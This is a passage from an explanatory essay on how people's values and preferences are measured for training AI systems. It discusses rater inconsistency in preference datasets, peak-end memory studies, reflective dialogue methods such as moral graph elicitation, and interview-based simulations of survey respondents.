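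The stricter test used only identical prompts and replies from the same model, which left 44 inconsistent cases. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

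These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the 44 cases include only people who were inconsistent. The content of the exchange also influenced the classification. The researchers reasoned that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethics or politics, and the researchers classified none of them as non-attitudes. For questions about values, the PRISM results offer a little support for constructed preferences and none for the idea that people have no views at all.

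#### What the PluriHarms ratings showed

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers could test how ratings changed with wording but not how they changed over time. They found three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

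The two reactor requests also received different average ratings, about 80 and 65, so averaging over people did not remove the effect of the wording. But one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference.

The most striking result uses another measure, the inconsistency ratio. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers calculated how much the person's ratings varied within the theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of the same person's ratings:

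inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random selection

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme are about as scattered as their ratings in general. Most people averaged below 1. When the researchers excluded people with high ratios, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. They also report that this moved mean ratings by about 13 points, but in their detailed results, 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent half of raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

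The ratio can't establish that the excluded ratings were meaningless, though if they were, even the smaller shift would matter. A careful rater who gives 20 to a mild request about privacy and 90 to a serious one varies more within that theme than someone who gives both 95. The ratio therefore counts some good judgement as inconsistency, which may partly explain why the "consistent" raters saw more harm. In the appendix, the researchers simulated votes by five raters at a time. Using only the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11, so some verdicts evidently depend on who votes.

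Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out such raters would improve a reward model. They argue against blaming the inconsistencies on inattention, because people who had passed attention checks also showed them. They could not predict a person's ratio from age, education, politics or personality, so a developer could not screen for it in advance.

### What averaging several questions rescues

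Political scientists have long had another explanation for Converse's results. Perhaps most voters have stable opinions, but single survey questions measure them badly. Random errors would then lower the two-year and four-year correlations equally, which is the pattern Converse took as evidence of guessing.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, tested this explanation by averaging people's answers to many questions in the same broad area, such as moral issues or government involvement in the economy. The more questions they averaged, the more stable people's positions became, in some cases approaching the stability of party loyalty. The averages also predicted presidential votes much better than single answers did. These results are hard to explain if most people answered at random, because averaging random answers produces neither stable positions nor better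 predictions.

The averaging formula from the previous section shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the answers to any two questions in an area correlate at only 0.2, whether people give them in the same interview or two years apart. Averages of ten questions would then correlate at 0.71 over the two years. A researcher who looked at the questions one at a time would see only the correlation of 0.2, which looks close to noise.

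Part of the instability is error, and Converse probably underestimated how many people have real political leanings. But people can have a broad leaning without having an opinion on every question it covers. A voter may generally favour a larger role for government and still have no view on who should supply electricity. RLHF usually depends on judgements about single replies, which are like the individual survey answers that looked so unstable before Ansolabehere and colleagues averaged them.

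Ansolabehere and colleagues also averaged different questions, whereas experience sampling usually repeats the same few. Different wordings push answers in different directions, so some of their effects cancel out in the average. Marta answers the same wording ninety times, so averaging her answers doesn't remove its effect. A researcher could get closer to Ansolabehere and colleagues' method by writing ten questions about honesty and rotating them across Marta's ninety forms.

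Stable averages don't refute Zaller and Feldman either. If most of Marta's considerations favour telling the truth, her answers will favour honesty on average, even if she makes up each one on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such an average can be useful. They regard preferring reply A to reply B in 75% of contexts as a weak but real preference, and think training on it can be defensible. They object when the variation comes from wording or presentation order, or when the person has no preference at all.

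They concede that raters probably have genuine preferences when one reply is plainly better, which exempts a good deal of ordinary training data from their criticism. If one reply gets the date of an election wrong, Marta doesn't have to make up a preference for the reply that gets it right. The criticism applies most to close calls, where honesty competes with kindness or balance looks like evasion.

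Close calls may also affect training disproportionately. Wu trained reward models after reversing 30% of the raters' choices. Most of the training signal survived when the reversed choices were between the most clearly different replies, but almost none survived when they were the closest calls. Reversing every close call does more damage than guessing, which would get about half of them right, but the reward models still depended heavily on the choices that raters are most likely to make up on the spot.

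## The view that reports from the moment beat reports from memory

When a dentist asks Marta whether it hurts, she can report what she feels, whereas she may have to make up a preference between two similar chatbot replies. Some psychologists think the main advantage of short, frequent questions is that people can answer them by reporting what they feel at the time.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did most to develop this view. In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis (2005) point out that to judge a past period, a person has to retrieve her feelings accurately and then combine them sensibly into one answer, neither of which is needed to report on the present. They estimate that people live through about 20,000 moments in a waking day and forget nearly all of them. Their example is a music lover who listens happily to a long symphony until a scratch on the disc makes a horrible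 noise near the end. He may say the noise ruined the whole experience, but it ruined only his memory of it, since he had already enjoyed the first half hour.

In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) proposed measuring happiness without relying on such memories. He defined a person's happiness over a period as the average of how good or bad each moment was. Experience sampling can estimate that average by asking people at random moments how good or bad they feel.

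### How a longer, worse episode can leave a better memory

Kahneman and others found that people judge a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its end (the peak-end rule), and that how long it lasted has little effect on their judgment (duration neglect).

Suppose Marta has two difficult phone calls with suppliers, and every five minutes she rates how unpleasant the call is, from 0 to 10. She rates the first call 2, 5 and 8, and then it ends. The second call gets the same three ratings but continues for another five minutes, which she rates 4.

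| Measure of unpleasantness | First call: 2, 5, 8 | Second call: 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ratings | 15 | 19 |
| Average of the ratings | 5 | 4.75 |
| Average of the peak and the end | 8 | 6 |

The second call contains everything unpleasant about the first, plus five more unpleasant minutes, so it must be worse overall. Under the peak-end rule, though, Marta will remember it as better. The ratings come from an earlier study described in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993). In that study, people read series of ratings that someone had supposedly made during an unpleasant experience, and judged 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. The peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgements, and duration for only another 3%.

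The average of each call's ratings also ranks the calls in the wrong order, because a mild ending lowers it. The sum ranks them correctly, and so does an average that covers the same length of time in both cases. If the rest of the hour wasn't unpleasant at all, Marta's average for the hour is 1.25 with the first call and 1.58 with the second. Random prompts have the same effect, because they reach her more often during long episodes than during short ones.

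Kahneman and Riis list five conditions that must hold for adding up ratings of moments to make sense. People must be able to tell good moments from bad ones and rank them by intensity, and different people's ratings must be comparable. Every moment must count equally, and the order of the feelings must not affect the total. The order of events can still affect how each moment feels, as when a big lunch comes before a tennis match instead of after it, but the ratings already reflect that.

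### The cold-water and colonoscopy studies

Kahneman and colleagues tested whether people would act on such a memory. They had 32 male students put one hand in painfully cold water, then the other after a break. In the short trial, the hand stayed in 14°C water for 60 seconds. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most students still found unpleasant. Half the students did the long trial first. They used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. Average discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, then fell by 2.65 points in the long trial.

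When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. Of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, 17 chose it, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. Seventeen students correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, but their beliefs about its length had little to do with their choice. The dial didn't cause the preference either, since 24 of 37 people chose the long trial in a repeat of the experiment without the dial.

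Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. They expect duration to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than anticipated, so they don't claim that people always ignore it.

Shadmehr (2013) summarizes a 1996 study in which Redelmeier and Kahneman followed 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones. The patients rated their pain every minute, then rated the total pain an hour after the procedure. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 67 minutes, so patients who added up their pain should have rated long ones much worse than short ones.

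Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, report a correlation of only 0.03 between the duration of a colonoscopy and the patient's later rating of it, compared with 0.67 for the average of peak and final pain. Another 53 patients gave no ratings during the procedure, while an observer estimated their pain. The peak and end of the observer's estimates predicted those patients' memories just as well (0.71), so being asked every minute hadn't created the pattern. Doctors' views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken.

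These memories also lasted. Shadmehr reports that colonoscopy patients' ratings six months later correlated at 0.77 with their first ones. A person can therefore give much the same answer for months even if that answer doesn't reflect how long the pain went on.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether patients remember a procedure as less unpleasant when it ends more mildly. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Patients in the second group rated their pain in the last three minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the first group. They also remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, later rating its discomfort at 4.4 instead of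 4.9.

### How badly memory distorts an experience

The peak-end pattern appears in many other studies. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's later judgements of it. The effect of duration was essentially zero.

They also found that the average of the whole experience predicted later judgements about as well as the peak and end did. This weakens the case against memory. A painful procedure usually has a bad peak, end and average, so all three will correlate with what the patient remembers. In the 2003 trial, average pain correlated more strongly with remembered discomfort (0.56) than pain at the worst moment (0.44) or in the last three minutes (0.33) did. Tully and Meyvis (*Questioning the End Effect*, 2016) also reproduced findings that seem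 to show an end effect, but concluded that people don't give a moment extra weight simply because it comes last.

People thus seem to remember fairly well how intense an experience typically was, but poorly how long it lasted. Looking back on a month of difficult customers, Marta may know roughly how unpleasant they were but misjudge how much of the month they took up.

In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (2025), Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues compared momentary and retrospective reports in everyday life. They had 1,889 people in Germany and Poland rate their happiness four or five times a day for four weeks. Afterwards everyone said how happy they were in general. Some also said how happy they had been over the four weeks, and others estimated the average of the ratings they had given.

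| Question asked afterwards | Variation explained by the average of momentary ratings | With the happiest and last moments added |
|---|---|---|
| How happy are you in general? | 46% | 48% |
| How happy were you over the past four weeks? | 34% | 35% |
| What was your average rating? | 55% | 55% |

The happiest and last moments added very little. Whole weeks sometimes had more influence, and people looking back over the four weeks gave extra weight to the last week. The study may underestimate the effect of peaks, because the average person's happiest moment was 5.49 on a scale that stopped at 6, which left little room for differences.

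Participants exaggerated in memory, recalling both more happiness and more anxiety than their momentary ratings indicated. Part of the gap in happiness could come from the schedule, since the prompts stopped at 6 or 6:30 p.m. and missed the evenings, when many people enjoy themselves most. The missed evenings would not easily explain why participants also remembered more anxiety.

The influence of peaks and ends may also fade with time. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in which peaks and ends predicted how people judged an event soon afterwards, but became less important between three and seven weeks later. By then, people relied more on general knowledge about the event than on its details.

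### Answers that come from beliefs about oneself

People also rely on general knowledge when a question covers a long or undefined period. Robinson and Clore set out this idea in a 2002 model, which Scharbert and colleagues summarize. When a question covers a short, specific period, people try to recall what happened. But they can't go through thousands of moments to work out how they usually feel, so they rely on what they believe about themselves.

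If a researcher asks Marta how much honesty mattered to her this morning, she may remember the conversation about the repair bill. If asked how much honesty matters to her in general, she may instead answer from a belief that she is an honest person. She could have formed that belief at twenty and never checked it against how she deals with customers.

Such beliefs can make groups look more different than their daily experience does. Kahneman and Riis cite a study by Oishi in which Japanese American students reported lower well-being than white American students when they looked back, but about the same when they reported in the moment. They suspect that something similar explains why French people report lower life satisfaction than Americans, though they had no evidence on how the two populations felt from moment to moment. A developer who compared countries using general questions about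 values could likewise mistake a difference in how people describe themselves for a difference in what matters to them day to day.

Scharbert and colleagues found mixed support for Robinson and Clore's model. If people answer a general question from beliefs about themselves, single moments should affect that answer least. But the happiest and last moments had their clearest effects on answers to the general question. Those answers also correlated with average momentary happiness at 0.68, compared with 0.58 for answers about the past four weeks. What people draw on to describe themselves in general seems somewhat connected to how they have been feeling.

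### Which kind of report predicts better

Even if momentary reports measure experience better, they often don't predict behaviour better. Kahneman and Riis describe a 2003 study of holidays by Wirtz and colleagues, in which the enjoyment people remembered differed substantially from what they had reported at the time. Of the two, only remembered enjoyment predicted whether they wanted to repeat the holiday.

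Redelmeier and colleagues found the same with actual behaviour. They followed their colonoscopy patients for a median of 5.3 years to see who returned for another one. Of those who had ranked the procedure as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who had ranked it as the least bad. Patients' pain ratings during the procedure didn't significantly predict who returned. But medical reasons mattered a good deal, and the milder ending made only a small difference. The return rate was 53% with the milder ending and 48% without it. That difference could be due to chance, although it became statistically significant after adjustment for patients' medical history and findings.

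These results are less of a problem for Kahneman than they seem. If people decide by consulting their memories, memory will predict their decisions even when it is a poor measure of what they went through. The students in the cold-water experiment nearly always chose the trial they remembered as easier, and most of them chose more pain as a result.

A developer would have to decide which of these to aim for. A chatbot that always takes Marta's side in arguments with her brother might please her every evening, and she might still regret using it. If the developer wants to predict whether she will keep her subscription, asking her one question at the end of the month could be more useful than asking ninety during it.

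In a 2018 paper on personality, Finnigan and Vazire used a test that didn't depend on people's own choices. They asked whether the average of many momentary self-reports could predict how other people saw a participant. In two samples, the averages correlated with other people's descriptions, but less strongly than a single general self-report did. Adding the averages to the general self-report did not significantly improve the prediction.

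This is a problem for the view that dozens of momentary reports reveal what a single question misses. The test somewhat favours general self-reports, because Marta's brother would also describe her in general terms and from memory, and he may have picked up her view of herself over the years. But if her momentary reports contained much that she overlooks when describing herself, someone who knows her well should have noticed some of it.

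Conner and Barrett argued in 2012 that momentary reports should be more useful for studying how experience affects the body, and retrospective reports for predicting deliberate choices. Kahneman and Riis similarly suggested that repeated stress might damage someone's health whether or not she remembers it, while a decision to divorce is more likely to follow from how she judges her marriage as a whole. They were speculating, because nobody had yet collected the data.

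By then Kahneman had also softened his earlier view that people's overall judgements of their lives were merely flawed measures of happiness. He and Riis thought these judgements mattered in themselves, because people base decisions on them and care about the story of their lives. They recommended measuring both momentary experience and overall judgements, and keeping the results separate.

### Mistakes about the present

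Even a report on the present can be wrong. In their 2007 book *Describing Inner Experience?*, the psychologist Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel interviewed a young woman they call Melanie about what had been in her mind just before a beeper sounded at random moments. Hurlburt believed that careful questioning could produce accurate descriptions. Schwitzgebel doubted that people know their own experience well enough for that, even when the moment has just passed.

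Two experts asked Melanie what she meant, whereas Marta has to answer on a four-point scale while a customer waits. Kahneman and Riis accept part of the criticism. A single scale of good and bad requires people to compare headaches with guilt and beautiful music, which they say "may be too much to ask from untrained introspection". They trust people more to say whether a moment is good or bad than to say how good or bad it is. By the same reasoning, Marta may know that honesty mattered to her in a conversation without knowing whether to rate it 3 or 4.

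The experiments on memory compare later judgements with reports from the moment, so they depend on those reports being roughly right. This seems a safe assumption for sharp pain. In the cold-water experiment, reported discomfort fell as expected when the water warmed. But there is no similar physical measurement against which to check reports of how much honesty matters to someone.

### From how an hour felt to whether it was worthwhile

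The studies of memory in this section concern pain, enjoyment and mood. None measured how important a value was to people, so they don't show that people misremember their values in the same way.

A perfect record of how Marta felt would still leave out much of what she cares about. Kahneman and Riis suggest asking people whether they are impatient for their current situation to end or would prefer it to continue. Suppose Marta is asked this throughout a night at the hospital with her father, and each time she is tired and frightened and wants the night to be over. Those hours would be among the worst in her record for the month, but she might think she had never made better use of a night.

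Marta's form avoids part of this problem because it asks what was important to her, not what was pleasant, so she could rate helping 4 during that night. But adding up her ratings would still treat every moment as equally informative. That is reasonable for pain, since each minute of it hurts, but less so for values, because a single decision to tell a customer the truth and lose his business may reveal more about her than fifty conversations in which she risked nothing by being honest. Memory's emphasis on intense moments distorts reports of past pain, but it could be an advantage when the aim is to learn someone's values.

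Random prompts would probably miss that decision. Suppose Marta's morning prompt can arrive at any time in a five-hour period and asks about the previous fifteen minutes. A twenty-minute conversation would have about a 12% chance of overlapping with the time she reports on. If an interviewer asked her at the end of the month to say when honesty had mattered most, she would almost certainly mention the decision, and the interviewer could ask her why.

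A record of Marta's moods might replace her memory of them, but momentary reports can't replace her general answer about her values in the same way. Her belief that she was happy last month can be wrong, because her happiness depended on how she felt at the time. But her belief that honesty is an important goal is at least part of what it means for her to value honesty. Schwartz defines values as beliefs of this kind. She can still overestimate how much the belief influences what she does, and momentary reports might help to expose that.

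Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin similarly limit their own theory to cases where people have already made a separate value judgement that the quality of experience is a relevant standard for judging an outcome. Marta might accept that standard for a visit to the dentist and reject it for the night with her father. A developer who only added up how she felt could not tell that she judged the two differently.

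## The view that values show in considered judgement

During the night at the hospital, Marta wants to go home and sleep. She also wants to be the kind of daughter who stays. Some philosophers think the second wish is better evidence of her values, because she would still stand by it after thinking it over.

Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in 1971. He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. His example is a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may feel the same conflict but doesn't care which desire he acts on.

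Charles Taylor, writing a few years later, held that people judge their desires by worth as well as by strength. They ask whether a desire is noble or base, courageous or cowardly, and Taylor called people who do this "strong evaluators". He thought that finding the words for such a judgement helps to form it. If Marta tells a friend that padding a bill would be shabby, she is partly working out what honesty means to her.

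Suppose a researcher asks Frankfurt's addict ninety times how much he wants the drug, and he nearly always answers 4. His average answer would be very reliable, but it would measure a desire he rejects, and asking more times would not change that.

This objection applies to experience sampling to a degree that depends on the question asked. Marta's form asks what was important to her, but another could ask whether she stands by what she just did, so even a short question can be about a second-order desire. However, a short form can't give her time to find the right words or to compare today's customer with last month's, and on Taylor's account she may need both.

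One difficulty for this view is explaining why a second-order desire should settle what a person values. Marta may wish she were tougher with customers only because her brother mocks her for being soft. That wish is about her own desires, but it doesn't seem to express her values any better than her softness does. Defenders therefore have to say what makes reflection good enough to trust, and AI researchers who build on the idea have to decide this in practice.

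### Learning a reward from a reflective dialogue

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that people often construct their preferences when they face something new, and try to help them do it carefully. Their method has four steps:

1. The person names a value, such as respect. A program sorts examples of an AI agent's behaviour into groups and shows her a typical one from each. She says whether the agent was respectful, and why.
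2. A language model guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she might consider. She says which ones matter. If this changes her mind, she goes through the examples again.
3. Once her view has settled, the model judges new examples and asks her about the one it is least sure of. Its uncertainty is 1 minus the gap between the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". An even split scores 1, and a split of 95% to 5% scores 0.1.
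4. The model then judges further behaviour with the whole conversation in front of it, and its verdicts serve as the reward.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether a character collecting apples and garbage in a small grid of orchards was behaving respectfully. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when it would harm someone whichever way it went. After a dialogue averaging 16 to 18 minutes, each person labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested how well the model predicted the labels. For comparison, they gave a model the person's comments on examples but not the reflective dialogue.

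In the orchard study, the reflective version was right 68% of the time and the other model 59%, where guessing would score 50%. In the car study, the figures were 65% and 53%, but the study had only nine people, so the gain of 12 percentage points could plausibly be anything from 4 to 27.

The conversations also showed that people understood the word "respect" differently. Blair and colleagues found 12 features that participants used to judge it. One person considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. Only one pair of participants used the same set. A neural network trained on everyone's labels together did no better than chance.

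In the car study, however, a larger number of simple labels worked better than reflection on a few examples. A small network trained on 30 of a person's own labels reached 79%, compared with 65% for the reflective model, which had discussed only six examples with each person. Reflection did get more out of a few examples, and a newer language model might narrow the gap, since the researchers used GPT-3.5.

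The accuracy figures also depend on what the researchers were predicting. Participants in the orchard study labelled the 50 scenarios in under 14 minutes, or about 16 seconds each, so the study tested whether reflection helps predict quick judgements made straight afterwards. The dialogue may have changed those judgements too. Seven of the 21 participants went back to revise their answers, and several said the system's suggestions had altered their idea of respect. Some of the nine-point gain may therefore have come from participants adopting criteria the system had suggested, which were in the reflective model's transcript but not in the comparison model's input.

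### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, based an interview on Taylor's idea. They define values as criteria for choosing that "are not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something she cherishes about the friendship.

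Moral Graph Elicitation was tried on 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion. An interviewer running on GPT-4 then asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, the interviewer could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, when the person had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. The interviewer then wrote a "values card" listing what the person pays attention to when choosing, and the person could edit the card. Of all participants, 97% ended up with a card, and even people who began with "Abortion is murder" could reach one.

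The cards are much more specific than a rating. Klingefjord and colleagues show how "honesty" can become three cards, one about matching one's claims to the evidence, one about how one's words could be misunderstood, and one about speaking from the heart when it feels risky. A 4 for honesty on Marta's form could mean any of these.

In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop among the arrows.

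The researchers ranked the values using PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then C gains from both judgements. "Informed autonomy", which came up most among women who had considered an abortion, rose to the top as more people took part. It fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. They see this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance, though it is a single example.

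Participants liked the process, and 89% thought their value had been placed fairly. But GPT-4 wrote the stories, which presented each change as a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. The researchers could test this by telling other participants the same story in reverse.

Participants endorsed cards written for a different request about as often as cards written for the request they had picked (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). The researchers conclude that the values carry over to new situations. The result could also mean that the cards are so agreeable that people endorse them in any situation, in which case the cards would give a chatbot less guidance than they seem to.

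The median participant finished everything in 15 minutes, which is a short time to reach a considered judgement about abortion. If each of Marta's ninety forms takes half a minute, she will spend 45 minutes on them, three times as long. The 2024 trial also ended once the graph was built. Klingefjord and colleagues were still training a model on a larger graph and did not yet know whether people would prefer to use that model.

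### A month of chat, judged afterwards

*AI and My Values* inferred people's values from a month of casual conversation with a chatbot called Day, then asked them whether the result was right. Day was told to behave like a curious friend but was not told to look for values. The participants, all in their twenties, talked with it for an average of 3.3 hours and filled in a questionnaire of 57 statements covering Schwartz's 19 values. In a long interview afterwards, they saw how a language model had interpreted their chats.

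Participants first explored a map of the topics they had discussed with Day. They then read answers to questions about values, such as what the wealthy owe society, and rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The model had written one answer from their chats, one from their questionnaire scores, one from random values and one as their opposite, but participants didn't know this. On questions that participants had written themselves, the chat answers averaged 4.83, the questionnaire answers 4.62, the random answers 3.70 and the opposite answers 2.27. On the question about wealth, the questionnaire answer was rated slightly higher than the chat answer.

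Nineteen numbers from a short questionnaire therefore did almost as well as weeks of conversation. The conversations may also have had an unfair advantage, because participants rated both what an answer said and how it sounded, and many of their comments were about tone.

The model then filled in the questionnaire for each person, using only the chats. It gave the same rating as the person 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. The 64% is only 20 percentage points above chance, since two ratings picked at random on a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time.

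The results also varied a lot between values. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement, but only 0.01 for freedom of thought. Yet three-quarters of its ratings for that value were within a point of the person's own. Nearly everyone probably rated freedom of thought highly, so the model could come close without learning anything about the individual.

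Many of the model's mistakes came from rating values low when people hadn't mentioned them. One man rated his country's security 5, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. Another rated caring for nature 6, and the model also gave it 2, although he had talked about meditation and expected the model to make the connection. A third rated wealth 5, but the model gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. Experience sampling has a similar weakness, because people will seldom give a high rating to a value that rarely comes up in their daily lives.

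Finally, participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart from their own questionnaire represented them better, and five preferred the model's chart. Some of the five had good reasons. One had misread several questions, and another thought Koreans like herself tend to choose the middle of a scale.

This favours the questionnaire, but answers to questions that people can misread are hardly considered judgements. Participants did most of their reflecting in the interview, when they read the model's reasons. One woman had rated caring for nature 5 and saw that the model had given it 2. She accepted the lower rating as fair, because she cared about nature but did little for it. On Frankfurt's view, her 5 could still be the right answer about her values, and the model's 2 could describe how she lives.

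### How far people agree with themselves

The participants filled in the questionnaire only once, so we can't know how closely their answers would have matched on another day. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of consistency in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The interviewees then took a survey and repeated it two weeks later. A language model given each person's transcript predicted 69% of their answers to 177 questions, while the interviewees gave the same answer both times 81% of the time.

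The study's best-known result is that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people they imitated, a figure that comes from dividing 69 by 81. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns against reading this as a raw agreement rate. It adds that the figure covers recorded questionnaire answers and doesn't measure the person over time.

If people change about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, nobody can expect to predict them all, however long the interview. But the limit on accuracy could be higher than 81%. Suppose Marta would answer yes to a question nine times out of ten. Two of her answers would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but always predicting yes would be right 90% of the time. A good enough model could therefore predict Marta's answers better than her own earlier answer does. If people's answers vary in this way, the 85% figure overstates how close the simulations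 came to the limit.

Much of the inconsistency also comes from relying on single answers. Participants' personality trait scores, which each combined eight to ten questions, correlated at 0.95 over the same two weeks.

In a later version of the study, Park and colleagues used a newer model and compared more kinds of information.

| What the prediction used | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
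| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| The full interview | 69.4% |
| The person's survey responses | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey responses together | 72.8% |
| A model given further training on participants' responses | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

In the 2024 version, interviews predicted people's answers better than surveys and other tests did. In the later version, that advantage disappeared, and interviews kept most of their usefulness even with four-fifths of the transcript removed. A long conversation doesn't seem to reveal much more about people's attitudes than ordinary survey questions do, at least when the predictions are tested against another survey. Combining interviews and surveys still works better than using either alone. Interviews gave better predictions about work, religion and social class, while surveys gave better predictions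 about attitudes.

Participants also played games in which they could share money or keep it. Simulations built from interviews or surveys predicted their choices no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Frankfurt could accept this, since his addict's considered judgement is a poor guide to whether the addict will take the drug. The finding is a bigger problem for a developer who hopes a long interview will show what people would choose.

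### How reflection can mislead

Thinking about one's reasons can also make judgements worse. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups made choices further from expert opinion than students who did neither.

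Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that looking for reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria. If Marta has to explain why she prefers one chatbot reply, she may mention its length because that is easy to put into words, and then start judging other replies by length.

The jam study could compare people's preferences with expert ratings, but there is no such standard for judging whether a person has ranked honesty wrongly. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that attitudes don't necessarily get worse after reflection and may even become better informed. They expect reflection to do harm partly because they assume that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone. That assumption seems reasonable for jam, but less so for an unfamiliar question such as how an AI agent should show respect. The jam study is therefore a better argument against making raters justify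 every choice between two replies than against interviewing them about what matters in their lives.

An interviewer can also lead people. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped their choice for the other. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Wu's raters also missed most of the swapped chatbot replies. People who accept a jam they have just rejected might also accept a values card that doesn't describe them, so the high approval in the moral graph trial is weak evidence that the cards were accurate.

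Something like this happened in *AI and My Values*. The man who had rated his country's security 5 read the model's explanation that he had never talked about the subject, and agreed that he didn't really think about it. The model had no evidence about his view, yet its explanation led him to doubt his answer.

However, people don't accept everything a model attributes to them. Participants mostly rejected the answers written as their opposite, and most preferred their own chart to the model's while they didn't know which was which. This suggests recording people's judgements before showing them the model's reasons. Klingefjord and colleagues could also show some participants a card from a stranger's interview and count how many accept it as their own.

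A long session is still a single occasion, so it has the same weakness as a single week of prompts. If Marta gives a two-hour interview in the week her father falls ill, she may talk about care and duty throughout. Neither Blair and colleagues nor Klingefjord and colleagues repeated their dialogues weeks later to see whether people reached the same conclusions. If the conclusions had changed, it would still be unclear which to follow.

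A longer interview in the same week wouldn't help. With the invented figures used earlier for a week of prompts, the results of two interviews held a year apart could not correlate above 0.60, however long each was. Splitting each two-hour interview into two one-hour sessions in different months and averaging the results would raise the limit to 0.75.

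## Whether a changed answer means a changed value

If Marta gave the same long interview twice and ranked her values differently the second time, she might have changed her mind about what matters. How likely that is depends largely on the time between interviews. Few people would be surprised if honesty fell from first place to third over ten years, but most would look for another explanation if it fell that far in three days.

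### How long values last

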